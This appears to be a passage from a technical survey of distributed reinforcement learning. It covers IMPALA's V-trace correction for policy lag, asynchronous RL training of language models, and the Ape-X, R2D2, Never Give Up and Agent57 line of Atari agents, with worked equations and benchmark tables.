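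| Agent | Score on DMLab-30 |
|---|---|
| A3C, deep network | 23.8% |
| IMPALA, shallow network | 37.1% |
| IMPALA, deep network, a separate agent for each task | 44.5% |
| IMPALA, deep network | 46.5% |
| IMPALA, deep network, population-based training | 49.4% |
| The same with eight learners | 49.1% |

*Population-based training* runs many copies of the agent with different settings, 24 in this case, and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with variations of the stronger ones. IMPALA with one learner took about ten hours to reach the level that A3C approached after 7.5 days, 18 times as long. At 30,000 frames a second, ten hours is about 1.1 billion frames.

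The IMPALA paper also reports training one agent on all 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of each, or 11.4 billion in total. The agent's median score was 59.7%. It was one of a population of 24, which together used about 274 billion frames, or 145 years of play.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that these scores also depended heavily on how returns were scaled. They kept IMPALA's architecture but rescaled the returns so that games with large or frequent rewards would not dominate the updates. The Atari median rose from 59.7% to 110.7%, and from 28.5% to 101.5% when play started from positions in human games.

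IMPALA's original score of 49.4% on DMLab-30 was well below what the architecture could achieve. Some tasks were impossible with the actions available to the original agent. A larger set of actions raised the score to 58.4%, and rescaling the returns then raised it to 72.8%.

### Was IMPALA more sample-efficient than A3C?

IMPALA's speed alone would let it reach a given score sooner, but Espeholt and colleagues report that it also needs less data than A3C. Their DMLab-30 learning curves support this, since every version of IMPALA did much better than A3C after the same number of frames.

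A small part of the headline gap between 49.4% and 23.8% comes from population-based training, which only IMPALA used. Without it, IMPALA scored 46.5% with the same kind of deep network and a search over the same range of settings, so population-based training accounts for about three of the 26 percentage points.

Network depth doesn't explain the gap on DMLab-30 either. Even the shallow version of IMPALA beat the deep version of A3C, although the deeper network gave IMPALA another nine points. Depth mattered more on Atari, where Espeholt and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game:

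| Mean score over 57 games | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 286% | 504% |
| IMPALA | 466% | 958% |

IMPALA scores well above A3C when both use the same network, but A3C with a deep network beats IMPALA with a shallow one. These scores are means, so a few games may account for much of IMPALA's lead.

One IMPALA agent trained on all 30 tasks averaged only two points more than 30 separate agents, but the effect varied a lot between tasks. The shared agent (with population-based training) scored 593 on picking out a described object, compared with 325 for the agent trained only on that task. On exploring a large outdoor map, it scored 12, compared with the specialist's 35. A3C also trained on all 30 tasks, so sharing can explain the gap between IMPALA and A3C only if IMPALA benefited from it more.

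Single-task experiments make that explanation less likely. IMPALA was ahead of A3C throughout training on four of five DeepMind Lab tasks, with the same shallow network and the same 24 combinations of settings for each method. But batched A2C was also ahead of A3C on those four tasks, and IMPALA beat batched A2C on only two of the five. IMPALA's advantage over A3C may therefore come more from a weakness of A3C, such as applying gradients to weights that have already changed, than from anything specific to IMPALA.

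An outside comparison by Liu and colleagues was less favourable to IMPALA. They ran IMPALA and A2C on one machine, each with 16 copies of the game in parallel, and stopped both once IMPALA finished 20 million steps. A2C was slower, so it had completed fewer steps, but it scored higher on 11 of 12 Atari games. In a football simulator, IMPALA failed to reach an average score of 0.4 within 5 million steps in five of 11 scenarios, while PPO failed in one.

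These tests used each program's default settings and far fewer actors than IMPALA was designed for, and Liu and colleagues were promoting their own synchronous method. Still, the evidence that IMPALA needs less experience than A3C does not extend to synchronous methods. Liu and colleagues attribute IMPALA's poor results to its actors' outdated policies, which V-trace is supposed to correct for.

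## Correcting for actors that run an outdated policy

*Policy lag* is the number of updates an actor's copy of the policy is behind the learner's (papers on language models call it *staleness*). V-trace treats learning from a lagging actor's data as off-policy learning, with the actor's outdated policy, μ, as the behaviour policy and the learner's current policy, π, as the target policy.

### How lag biases an update

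Suppose a game has a single decision between two actions, where the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. The actor takes them with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), but the learner has since moved to (0.9, 0.1). The learner's policy is worth 0.9, but the rewards in the actor's data average 0.5. A value function trained on that data estimates the value of the actor's outdated policy.

The policy update also goes wrong, because it can favour one of two equally good actions. Suppose both actions earn the same reward, which is above the baseline. The actor-critic update then makes whichever action the actor took more likely. With the usual softmax policy, the size of that push is one minus the action's current probability, so 0.1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second. If the learner's current policy had collected the data, the first action would appear nine times as often with a push one-ninth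 as strong, and the pushes would cancel. In the actor's data the actions appear equally often, so the stronger pushes towards the second action outweigh those towards the first, and the policy drifts back towards (0.5, 0.5). If the reward is below the baseline, the policy drifts the other way and the second action's probability falls almost to zero.

### Importance weights and their products

The standard remedy multiplies each sample by its importance weight:

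wₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

In the example, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the first action and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the second. When the first action earns 1 and the second 0, the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.9, which is correct.

A return depends on many actions, so correcting it means multiplying the weights of all those actions. *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as the simplest correction, but one with high variance. Suppose the actor picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, while the learner's current policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are then 1.8 and 0.2. Over 20 such decisions, the product of the weights still averages 1, but its variance is about 19,800. If the actor takes each action ten times, the product is about 0.00004. If it takes the first action all 20 times, which happens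 about once in a million episodes, the product is about 127,000. Most batches would therefore teach the learner almost nothing, and a rare batch would cause an update large enough to ruin the network.

Capping the weights limits the variance, but then the average is no longer exactly right. The question is where to put the caps.

### The V-trace target

V-trace starts from the ordinary multi-step return and rewrites it as the current estimate plus a series of errors:

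rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ V(sₜ₊ₙ) = V(sₜ) + δₜ + γ δₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ δₜ₊ₙ₋₁

where δₖ = rₖ + γ V(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ). The two sides are equal because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Each error can now have its own weight. The error δₖ depends on the action aₖ, so it needs that action's weight. It also needs the weights of all the earlier actions, because the agent reached state sₖ only by taking them. Espeholt and colleagues cap these two kinds of weight separately:

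ρₖ = min(ρ̄, wₖ) and cₖ = min(c̄, wₖ)

The target is then

vₜ = V(sₜ) + ρₜ δₜ + γ cₜ ρₜ₊₁ δₜ₊₁ + γ² cₜ cₜ₊₁ ρₜ₊₂ δₜ₊₂ + …

Everything after ρₜ δₜ contains the factor γ cₜ. What remains after taking that factor out is the same series one step later, which is vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ₊₁). This gives the recursive form:

vₜ = V(sₜ) + ρₜ δₜ + γ cₜ (vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ₊₁))

The learner can therefore compute all the targets in one backward pass through the trajectory. If the actor is up to date and both caps are at least 1, every weight is 1 and the target is the ordinary multi-step return.

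Take three steps with γ = 0.9, all current values at 0, a reward of 1 at the third step only, and weights of 3, 0.5 and 1. With both caps at 1, the targets from last to first are:

- v₃ = 1 × 1 = 1
- v₂ = 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45
- v₁ = 0.9 × 1 × 0.45 = 0.405

Without any correction, the first target would be 0.9² = 0.81. With full weights it would be 0.81 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.215, because the learner's policy is 1.5 times as likely as the actor's to take the first two actions. V-trace instead lowers the target, because it caps the first weight but applies the second in full.

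*Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) criticises this feature of step-by-step caps because it can cut off a return too early and slow learning. In the example, capping the running product instead would leave it at min(1, 1.5) = 1, for a target of 0.81. The paper proves convergence for a broad class of methods whose weights depend on the whole past.

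V-trace is closely related to Retrace, which *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* introduced for action values. Retrace also caps each weight at 1. Actor-critic methods such as A3C learn state values, so Espeholt and colleagues needed a version for those.

The policy update uses the targets as follows:

θ ← θ + α ρₜ (rₜ + γ vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The update uses rₜ + γ vₜ₊₁ instead of vₜ because vₜ stays close to the old estimate V(sₜ) whenever ρₜ is small, which would make it a poor measure of how good the action was. Whichever target is used, the weights correct only for which actions the actor took, and the states in the batch are still the ones that the outdated policy visited.

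### What the two caps control

The cap ρ̄ determines which policy's value the learner ends up with. Training settles when the weighted errors average zero, and Espeholt and colleagues show that this gives the value of a policy whose probabilities are proportional to

min(ρ̄ μ(a | s), π(a | s))

With the actor at (0.5, 0.5), the learner at (0.9, 0.1) and ρ̄ = 1, the two minimums are 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum gives the policy (0.83, 0.17). In the one-decision game, V-trace would learn a value of 0.83, which is much closer to the correct 0.9 than the uncorrected 0.5 is. A cap of 1.8 or more would give the learner's policy here, and a cap of 0.2 or less would give the actor's.

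The cap c̄ changes the speed of learning but not that final value, because the c weights multiply only the later errors, which average zero by the time training settles. If c̄ is close to 0, a reward moves back about one step per update, as in the corridor with one-step bootstrapping. A higher cap carries the reward further, but it also brings back the variance because the c weights are multiplied together. The ρ weights never multiply one another, so ρ̄ can safely be the larger of the two.

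These results are guaranteed for tables but not for neural networks. In practice Espeholt and colleagues set both caps to 1 after trying 1, 10 and 100 for ρ̄. IMPALA's V-trace therefore evaluates a policy somewhere between the actor's and the learner's, so outdated actors could still have caused IMPALA's poor scores on a single machine, as Liu and colleagues suspected.

### How much the correction helped

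Espeholt and colleagues tested the correction on five DeepMind Lab tasks. They compared it with other methods, including one-step importance sampling, which multiplies each policy update by its capped weight but does not correct the value targets. They also repeated each test with half of every batch drawn from a replay buffer, which makes the data much older. They averaged the scores over each method's three best settings.

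| Task | V-trace | One-step | No correction | V-trace, replay | One-step, replay | No correction, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 46.8 | 51.8 | 40.3 | 47.1 | 54.7 | 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 32.9 | 35.9 | 29.1 | 35.8 | 34.4 | 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 34.5 | 26.4 | 2.8 |
| Finding goals | 229.2 | 215.8 | 94.9 | 250.8 | 204.8 | 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 | 43.7 | 16.1 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 11.2 |

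Without correction, even the small lag in ordinary IMPALA training sharply lowered scores on the last three tasks. GA3C's correction, which adds a small constant to the action probabilities, nearly restored the score on fruit collection (41.5) but did not improve it on laser tag (4.3).

The evidence for V-trace over the simpler one-step weights is weaker. Without replay, one-step weights did better on two of the five tasks and equally well on fruit collection. So when lag is small, most of the benefit seems to come from weighting the policy update, and little from correcting the values. With replay, V-trace did better on four tasks, but one-step weights did clearly better on the water maze. V-trace was also the only method that improved with replay on all five tasks.

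### Long answers and idle GPUs

Reinforcement learning for language models has the same problem. The state is the text so far, each token is an action, and the actors are copies of the model that write answers. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *AREAL* that most large systems had been synchronous, meaning they finished a whole batch of answers before updating the model.

An Atari actor can stop after 100 steps, but a language model must finish its answer before a program can check it. The slides for *AReaL* give the example of a batch in which most answers take ten minutes and one takes two hours. A GPU that finishes in ten minutes is then idle for 92% of the two hours.

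*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median, both on a public set of maths problems and in production at the Chinese company Meituan. Writing answers takes 50% to 80% of the time in each training step. Adding GPUs doesn't speed up a single long answer much, because the model writes its tokens one after another and the speed depends mainly on memory. Dropping the long answers would save time, but would tend to remove the most elaborate reasoning.

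In AReaL, generation and training each run at their own pace. When new weights arrive, unfinished answers continue under the new weights, so one answer can contain text from several versions of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that AReaL limits lag by restricting how far generation can run ahead of training, and that it trains on older answers first. After a switch in the middle of an answer, the new model has to read the text so far again, because the stored calculations for that text belong to the old weights.

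DORA keeps several versions of the model running at once, so each answer finishes under the version that started it. It allows at most K versions and can drop the oldest only after all of that version's answers have gone to training, which keeps the lag within a fixed limit. As old versions finish their answers, DORA moves their GPUs to the newest version. Without this step, generation took 2.3 times as long as in synchronous training.

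With a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training, and 1.11 times as many as a system that switches weights mid-answer. Most of the gain therefore comes from training asynchronously, and much less from the choice of asynchronous design. Meituan has used DORA on 4,096 processors to train a model of about 500 billion parameters. In that run, generation was 3.6 times faster on maths and up to 6.2 times faster on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

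Hu and colleagues also compared rewards during training with K = 3. DORA's rewards stayed close to those of synchronous training, while switching weights mid-answer ended with lower rewards under the same limit. That run lasted only 100 steps, which is short for a test of stability.

### What lag costs

Li, Ling and colleagues varied the limit while training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on maths problems. They used only answers that were at most k updates old. Larger values of k slowed early learning, and k = 8 slowed it most. They compared the runs at equal numbers of updates, so the lag made the model need more experience.

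An asynchronous run can tolerate somewhat worse updates because it makes them faster. In a timed comparison on six GPUs, an update took 26 seconds with asynchronous training and 97 seconds with synchronous training, a ratio of 3.7. But the extra updates did not always make up for their lower quality. Within 300 updates, the best average accuracy over six maths tests was 36.3% for asynchronous training and 41.1% for synchronous training. For a smaller model that could also run code while solving problems, the figures were 29.2% and 45.1%.

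Part of this lag is useless. Li, Ling and colleagues split it into the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer and the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits for training. Suppose version 10 writes the first half of an answer, version 12 writes the second half, and training uses it at version 15. The average lag is then 4 updates, 1 from writing and 3 from waiting. Some writing lag is unavoidable when answers are long, but waiting lag arises only because the system produces answers faster than it can train on them.

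PACE throws away finished answers when the queue gets too long, starting with those that have waited longest or whose text the current model would give a very different probability. Ranking by age alone would mostly remove long answers, which tend to belong to harder problems. PACE reached 41.3% on the six tests at 28 seconds per update, so it kept nearly all the speed and matched the accuracy of synchronous training. It generates some answers that it never trains on, which is another case of using more experience to save time.

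Larger lags can ruin a run. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO on data that was 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates old. The run with fresh data was stable. The other three collapsed at about steps 220, 150 and 130, respectively, and never recovered.

Before each collapse, successive gradients began to point in similar directions, whereas with fresh data they were nearly at right angles. Delayed feedback would explain this. At a lag of 16, the data do not yet reflect the last 16 updates, so the learner keeps repeating a correction and overshoots. The gradients started to align well before the collapse, around step 80 in the run that collapsed at step 150.

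### Same weights, different probabilities

Data can be off-policy even when there is no lag at all. Most systems write answers with one program, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as Megatron. The two programs do the arithmetic in different ways and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this effect from real policy change by splitting the importance weight in two:

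π(now) / μ = [π(now) / π(then)] × [π(then) / μ]

Here μ is the probability recorded by the program that wrote the answer, and π(then) is the probability the training program would have assigned with the same weights. The first factor comes from updates made since then, and the second from differences between the two programs' software.

The second factor is usually close to 1 for a single token, but the small errors accumulate over a long answer. Suppose the programs disagree by about 1% on each token, in random directions. Over 10,000 tokens, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the weight of the whole answer is typically off by a factor of almost three.

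PPO and GRPO use a safeguard called clipping, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has moved by more than a set amount, often 20%, in the direction the reward favours. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that ordinary clipping can't remove the software mismatch. Clipping acts on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and if the training program supplies both, the mismatch doesn't appear in that ratio.

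The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, called experts, because a rounding difference can change which experts are chosen. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists the usual remedies, including recording the choice of experts and replaying it during training, using a more precise number format in both programs, and capping importance weights. *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that making the two programs agree does not address lag.

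*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is more than a fixed numerical flaw. It finds that the mismatch grows during training along with gradient noise, and that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer keeps the mismatch under control. The two accounts seem compatible. Rounding could cause the mismatch, while large, noisy updates push the model to where rounding matters more.

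Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Stale but Stable* that the effects of lag and software mismatch add up. They trained a mixture-of-experts model, sending new weights to the actors after every update (a lag of 1) or every eight (a lag of 8). GRPO and GSPO, a variant that uses one averaged ratio for the whole answer, both collapsed late in training at a lag of 8 but not at a lag of 1. Replaying the choice of experts prevented the collapse at a lag of 8, although it corrects only the software mismatch. So lag was probably necessary for the collapse but not sufficient.

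### Corrections for language models

GRPO has no value function, so it can use V-trace's weight on the policy update but not its value targets. Capping that weight for each token closely resembles IMPALA's one-step correction. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) tested this on school maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose actors received new weights only every 96 updates. Uncorrected GRPO ended at 10% to 28% accuracy in three runs. With token weights capped at 2, it ended at 76% to 79%. At an interval of 64 updates, even uncorrected GRPO finished above 74%, so the damage can appear suddenly as lag grows.

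Like V-trace, a token's weight corrects for the choice of that token but not for the text before it, which the outdated model wrote. Weighting the whole answer would correct for both, but it requires multiplying thousands of weights, one for each token.

*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for whole answers. In its setting, full weights give the right gradient on average at any lag. Lag makes the weights vary more, so the designer has to cap them, and the caps introduce the bias. The paper's method, group-mass capping, is therefore designed to cap as little as possible. Suppose four answers to one problem have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 5, which average 1.5, and the limit is 1.2. A rule that drops every answer above the limit would discard the fourth. Group-mass capping multiplies all four weights by 0.8, which brings the average down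 to 1.2 and keeps their proportions.

Yang and colleagues adjust the clipping instead. They find the 10% of tokens whose probabilities have changed most and limit their further change more tightly. The usual limit is 20%. A token just past the cut-off is allowed about half of that, and one that has changed twice as much (on a logarithmic scale) is allowed a fifth. Xu and colleagues modify the gradient rather than the weights. When the gradient's direction is too similar to that of the previous one, their method, GAC, shrinks the part the two share, and in extreme cases it skips the update.

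Each study reports that its remedy recovers much or all of the loss:

| Study | Lag in updates | Accuracy without lag | With lag | With lag and the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ling and colleagues, 8B model | Varies | 41.1% | 36.3% | 41.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, 8B model | 16 | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, 30B model | 8 | – | 31.5% | 34.8% |
| Pan, 1.5B model | 0 to 95 | – | 10–28% | 76–79% |
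| He and colleagues, 1.7B model | 128 | – | 35.3% | 59.0% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be ranked against one another. The gain in Yang and colleagues' row is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from combining their clipping with expert replay. Replay alone reached 33.1%, and the remaining difference is about four correct answers out of 240.

The number of updates is also a poor measure of how outdated an actor is. Xu and colleagues' model collapsed at a lag of 8, while Pan's uncorrected runs did not collapse at lags of up to 63. The effect of lag depends on how far the policy has moved, which depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the model as well as the number of updates.

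A remedy may also work only over a limited range of lags. He and colleagues tested GAC at average lags of about 140 to 160 updates, roughly ten times the lag at which it had matched synchronous training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GAC averaged 35.6% over six tests, plain GRPO 36.1% and group-mass capping 59.6%. He and colleagues were promoting group-mass capping, their own method, but a lag that large is a fair test of controlling the gradient without controlling the weights.

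Pan's main finding is a reason to be careful with all these comparisons. Pan tested a new method, SAN, that needs no importance weights, and at first it beat the standard corrections in every test. A line-by-line check of the code and logs then found several mistakes in the set-up. The PPO baseline compared the learner's probabilities with themselves, so its clipping never took effect. In a second training program, a faulty queue made the first 33 updates reuse the same 48 answers, and the importance-weighted runs fell to zero reward. When every update used a new batch, those runs reached 67% to 68% accuracy. SAN still led by 7 to 10 points there, but its advantage disappeared in the first program.

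## Shared replay and varied exploration: from Ape-X to Agent57

IMPALA has to correct for its actors' outdated policies, and it discards most experience soon after using it. Q-learning is off-policy and works better with old data, so Ape-X, a 2018 system from DeepMind, has hundreds of actors fill one shared replay buffer. R2D2, Never Give Up, Agent57 and MEME all build on that design, mainly changing how the actors explore and how much the learner extracts from each step.

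### Ape-X: one buffer for hundreds of actors

In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) trained Ape-X on Atari with 360 actors, each running its own copy of the game on one processor core. The actors send their transitions to a single buffer that holds about 2 million. One learner with a GPU draws batches of 512 from the buffer and updates the network. Each actor copies the latest weights every 400 frames, or about every 2.8 seconds.

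Gorila gave each actor a separate buffer and shared only gradients. With a shared buffer, one actor's rare success becomes training data for the whole system. Experience also goes out of date more slowly than gradients, so machines can exchange it in large, infrequent batches.

The learner draws surprising transitions more often, a technique called *prioritised replay*. If δₖ is the difference between the target and the estimated value for transition k, the probability of drawing that transition is

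P(k) = |δₖ|^0.6 / Σⱼ |δⱼ|^0.6

where the sum runs over the whole buffer. A transition with ten times the error therefore comes up about four times as often. This would bias the average update towards surprising moments, so the learner also multiplies each update by a weight proportional to P(k)^−0.4. That undoes part of the bias, and the transition with ten times the error ends up with about 2.3 times the weight overall.

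Earlier versions of prioritised replay gave every new transition the highest priority so far, until the learner had sampled it once. With hundreds of actors, the learner would train on little except the newest data. In Ape-X, the actors instead compute each transition's initial priority. This takes almost no extra computation, because they have already estimated the Q values to choose their actions.

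Each actor also has its own fixed exploration rate. Actor i of N, counting from 0, takes a random action with probability

εᵢ = 0.4^(1 + 7i/(N − 1))

The rates run from 40% down to about 0.07%, and half of the actors are below 1.6%. An actor at 40% tries many unusual moves but rarely survives long enough to reach the later parts of a game. An actor at 0.07% plays about 1,500 steps, or 100 seconds, between random actions, so it can explore parts of the game that can be reached only by playing well.

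Ape-X makes little use of most of its experience. The actors produce about 12,500 transitions a second and the learner draws about 9,700, so the learner uses each transition 0.8 times on average, compared with eight times in DQN. The average transition also stays in the buffer for less than three minutes. Many transitions never reach the learner, and the priority rule largely determines which ones do.

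After five days and 22.8 billion frames, Ape-X had a median score of 434% over the 57 games. Rainbow had reached 223% in ten days with 200 million frames. Ape-X therefore used half the time but 114 times as many frames. Because its batches are much larger, it also trained on about ten times as many samples, so the higher score cannot be attributed to the extra frames alone.

### Do more actors help by themselves?

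In a cleaner test, Horgan and colleagues kept the learner's update rate fixed and changed only the number of actors. They trained Ape-X for 35 hours on six games with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 actors. Scores rose consistently with the number of actors, so the learner benefited more from fresh experience than from replaying old experience again.

One possible explanation was that a buffer of fixed size holds newer data when more actors fill it. To test this, the researchers ran 32 actors and stored every transition eight times, which replaced the buffer's contents as quickly as 256 actors would. The scores did not match those of 256 real actors, and the duplicates sometimes lowered them.

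Using only six exploration rates instead of the full range lowered overall scores slightly, but they were still good. Prioritisation mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Agents that sampled uniformly from the buffer also gained from extra actors, and with 256 actors the prioritised version did as well or better on seven of nine games. Most of the benefit seems to come from the larger and more varied supply of experience.

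But varied exploration rates were not enough for the hardest games. Ape-X scored slightly below zero on Pitfall! and 2,500 on Montezuma's Revenge, about half the human reference score.

### R2D2: replay for an agent with a memory

DQN and Ape-X choose each action from the last four images, about a quarter of a second of play. An agent with a recurrent network can remember more, but this complicates replay. When the learner draws a sequence from the middle of a game, it can't compute what the network would do there without the contents of the network's memory at that moment.

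In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski presents Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN (R2D2), an agent that deals with this problem by storing the contents of the network's memory along with each sequence. Starting each sequence with an empty memory would be simpler, but it would train the network in a situation that rarely occurs during play. Older weights produced the stored memory, though, and the current network may represent the same past differently. Importance weights can't correct this form of policy lag.

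R2D2 therefore adds a *burn-in*. The learner runs the current network over the first part of the sequence without training on it, which lets the memory adjust to the new weights. It then trains on the rest.

R2D2 also drops DQN's cap on rewards and compresses large values instead. A value of 100 becomes about 9 and a value of 10,000 becomes about 109, so the network can still distinguish large rewards from small ones.

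R2D2 roughly quadrupled the previous best median score on Atari and was the first agent to pass the human reference on 52 of the 57 games. It fell short on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing and Solaris. It scored zero on Pitfall! and did slightly worse than random play on Skiing.

### Never Give Up: two kinds of novelty

In Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, random actions almost never reach a reward, so an agent needs some other reason to go to new places. An *intrinsic reward* rᵢ provides one, and the agent trains on

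r = rₑ + β rᵢ

where rₑ is the reward from the game and β sets how much exploration counts. Earlier intrinsic rewards usually faded as a place became familiar. An agent then had no reason to go back, even if the way to the next reward led through that place.

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined a bonus for novelty within the current episode with one for novelty over the agent's lifetime. The episodic bonus is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits to the same state in that episode. Exact repeats are rare, so the agent estimates n by comparing the current state with the most similar ones in a memory of the episode. A stored state at distance d counts as

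K = 0.001 / (d²/d̄² + 0.001)

visits, where d̄² is a running average of squared distances between neighbours. An identical state counts as one visit, and a state at the typical distance counts as about a thousandth. With ten neighbours at the typical distance, the bonus is about 10. If four of the ten are identical to the current state, it drops to about 0.5. The memory empties when a new episode begins, so a room that the agent has seen thousands of times earns the full bonus again in the next game.

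Raw images would be a poor basis for this comparison, because an agent on a busy street could keep earning novelty rewards by standing still and watching the traffic. Never Give Up (NGU) therefore trains a network to predict, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. Traffic doesn't help with that prediction, so training does little to make the network represent it. The researchers tested the idea in a maze whose walls change colour at random on every step, where an agent that compared raw images would treat every image as new.

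The lifetime bonus uses *random network distillation*. A fixed network with random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its errors are large for unfamiliar images and shrink as those images become familiar. NGU converts the error into a multiplier between 1 and 5 for the episodic bonus, so the multiplier never reduces that bonus.

An agent that always seeks novelty will not play for the highest score, so NGU learns a family of policies with one network. One policy has β = 0 and is trained only on the game's reward, while the others have increasing values of β up to 0.3. The exploring policies find the rewards, and sharing a network with them helps the β = 0 policy learn to collect those rewards.

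NGU scored 8,400 on Pitfall!, compared with a human reference of about 6,500. It was the first agent to earn a positive score on that game without human demonstrations or hand-designed features. But it did worse than R2D2 at some ordinary games. In Surround, it played about as badly as a random agent, while R2D2 played perfectly. NGU passed the human reference on 51 games, one fewer than R2D2.

### Agent57's 32 policies

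Agent57 has 256 actors and a family of 32 policies, each with its own exploration weight β and discount factor γ. The most score-seeking policy has β = 0 and γ = 0.9999, and the most exploratory one has β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99.

One measure of a policy's horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps, or less than seven seconds of play, for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 steps, or 11 minutes, for γ = 0.9999. Intrinsic rewards arrive at almost every step, so an exploring policy can learn well with a short horizon, but a policy that pursues a rare game reward often needs a long one.

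NGU gave every policy an equal share of the play. In Agent57, each actor has a *bandit*, a simple algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. At the start of an episode, the bandit usually picks the policy j with the highest value of

(average game score with j) + 1/√(number of episodes with j)

Both terms cover only the last 160 episodes, because the best policy changes as the agent learns. The last term favours policies that the actor has seldom tried recently. In half of the episodes, the actor instead picks a policy at random. Each actor needs its own bandit because the actors take random actions at different rates, as in Ape-X, and the rate can affect which policy scores best.

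In Skiing, the bandit quickly settled on policies with a long horizon. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, it began with exploratory policies and moved towards score-seeking ones later in training. The bandit helped even without intrinsic reward. In James Bond, R2D2 with a fixed discount factor learned to finish the game with about 30,000 points, while R2D2 with a bandit learned to delay the ending and collect about 140,000.

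Agent57 also trains on longer sequences than R2D2, 160 steps instead of 80. This matters most in Solaris, where a version of R2D2 scored 52,501 with the longer sequences and 6,566 with the shorter ones.

### The random coin

The remaining change is in how the network represents value. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues demonstrated the problem this addresses with a small task called "random coin". The agent and a coin start at random positions in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. The episode ends when the agent reaches the coin, which earns 1 point, or after 200 steps.

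A score-seeking policy should walk straight to the coin, while an exploring policy should avoid it because picking it up leaves no new squares to visit. The two policies therefore need opposite values for the same move.

The values also differ greatly in size. Suppose every new square earned an intrinsic reward of 1. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, a walk over 200 new squares would be worth about 26, while the coin is worth at most 1. If one network estimates both values, a 4% error in the larger is as big as the coin's entire value.

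The experiment showed this effect after 150 million frames. With a single network, NGU's score-seeking policy had more and more trouble reaching the coin as the researchers raised the largest β. Agent57 avoids this by using two networks with separate weights:

Q = Qₑ + βⱼ Qᵢ

Qₑ learns only from the game's reward and Qᵢ only from the intrinsic reward, but both evaluate the policy that picks the action with the highest total value. Learning the two separately would give the same answer as learning the total directly if the values were stored in a table, but it works better with neural networks because each network can adapt to the size and noise of one kind of reward. With separate networks, the score-seeking policy did well over a much wider range of β in the random coin task.

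Surround has the same structure as the coin task. The player scores by trapping an opponent, which restarts the round, so an exploring policy does better by wandering around than by scoring. Separate networks raised NGU's score on Surround from −9.3 to 9.8, close to the maximum of 10.

### What each part contributed

These are scores on six of the ten games that the researchers chose as especially challenging:

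| Game | Human | NGU | NGU with separate networks | NGU with bandit | Agent57, 80-step sequences | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 19,094 | 11,540 | 7,620 | 7,967 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 15,334 | 15,195 | 2,980 | 16,403 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100,314 | 63,953 | 43,823 | 80,582 | 79,716 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −24,271 | −19,818 | −4,052 | −4,279 | −4,203 |
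| Solaris | 12,327 | 7,254 | 44,771 | 43,964 | 17,254 | 44,200 |
| Surround | 6.5 | −9.3 | 9.8 | −7.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 |

The bandit accounts for the success on Skiing and the separate networks for the success on Surround. An agent with only one of these changes does not pass the human reference on all six games. Longer sequences raise the score on Solaris but do not seem essential, since Agent57 with 80-step sequences also passes the reference on all ten challenging games. Many of these averages come from only three runs that differed widely, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences.

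Agent57 does worse than NGU on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It gave up some of NGU's strength in exploration to avoid failing elsewhere.

### Fifty-seven games, and higher averages elsewhere

Agent57 needed 5 billion frames to pass the human reference on 51 games and 78 billion to pass it on all 57. The complete runs compare as follows with those of its predecessors and of MuZero:

| 57 games | Agent57 | R2D2 with bandit | NGU | R2D2 | MuZero |
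|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 54 | 51 | 52 | 51 |
| Mean, scores capped at 100% | 100% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 90% |
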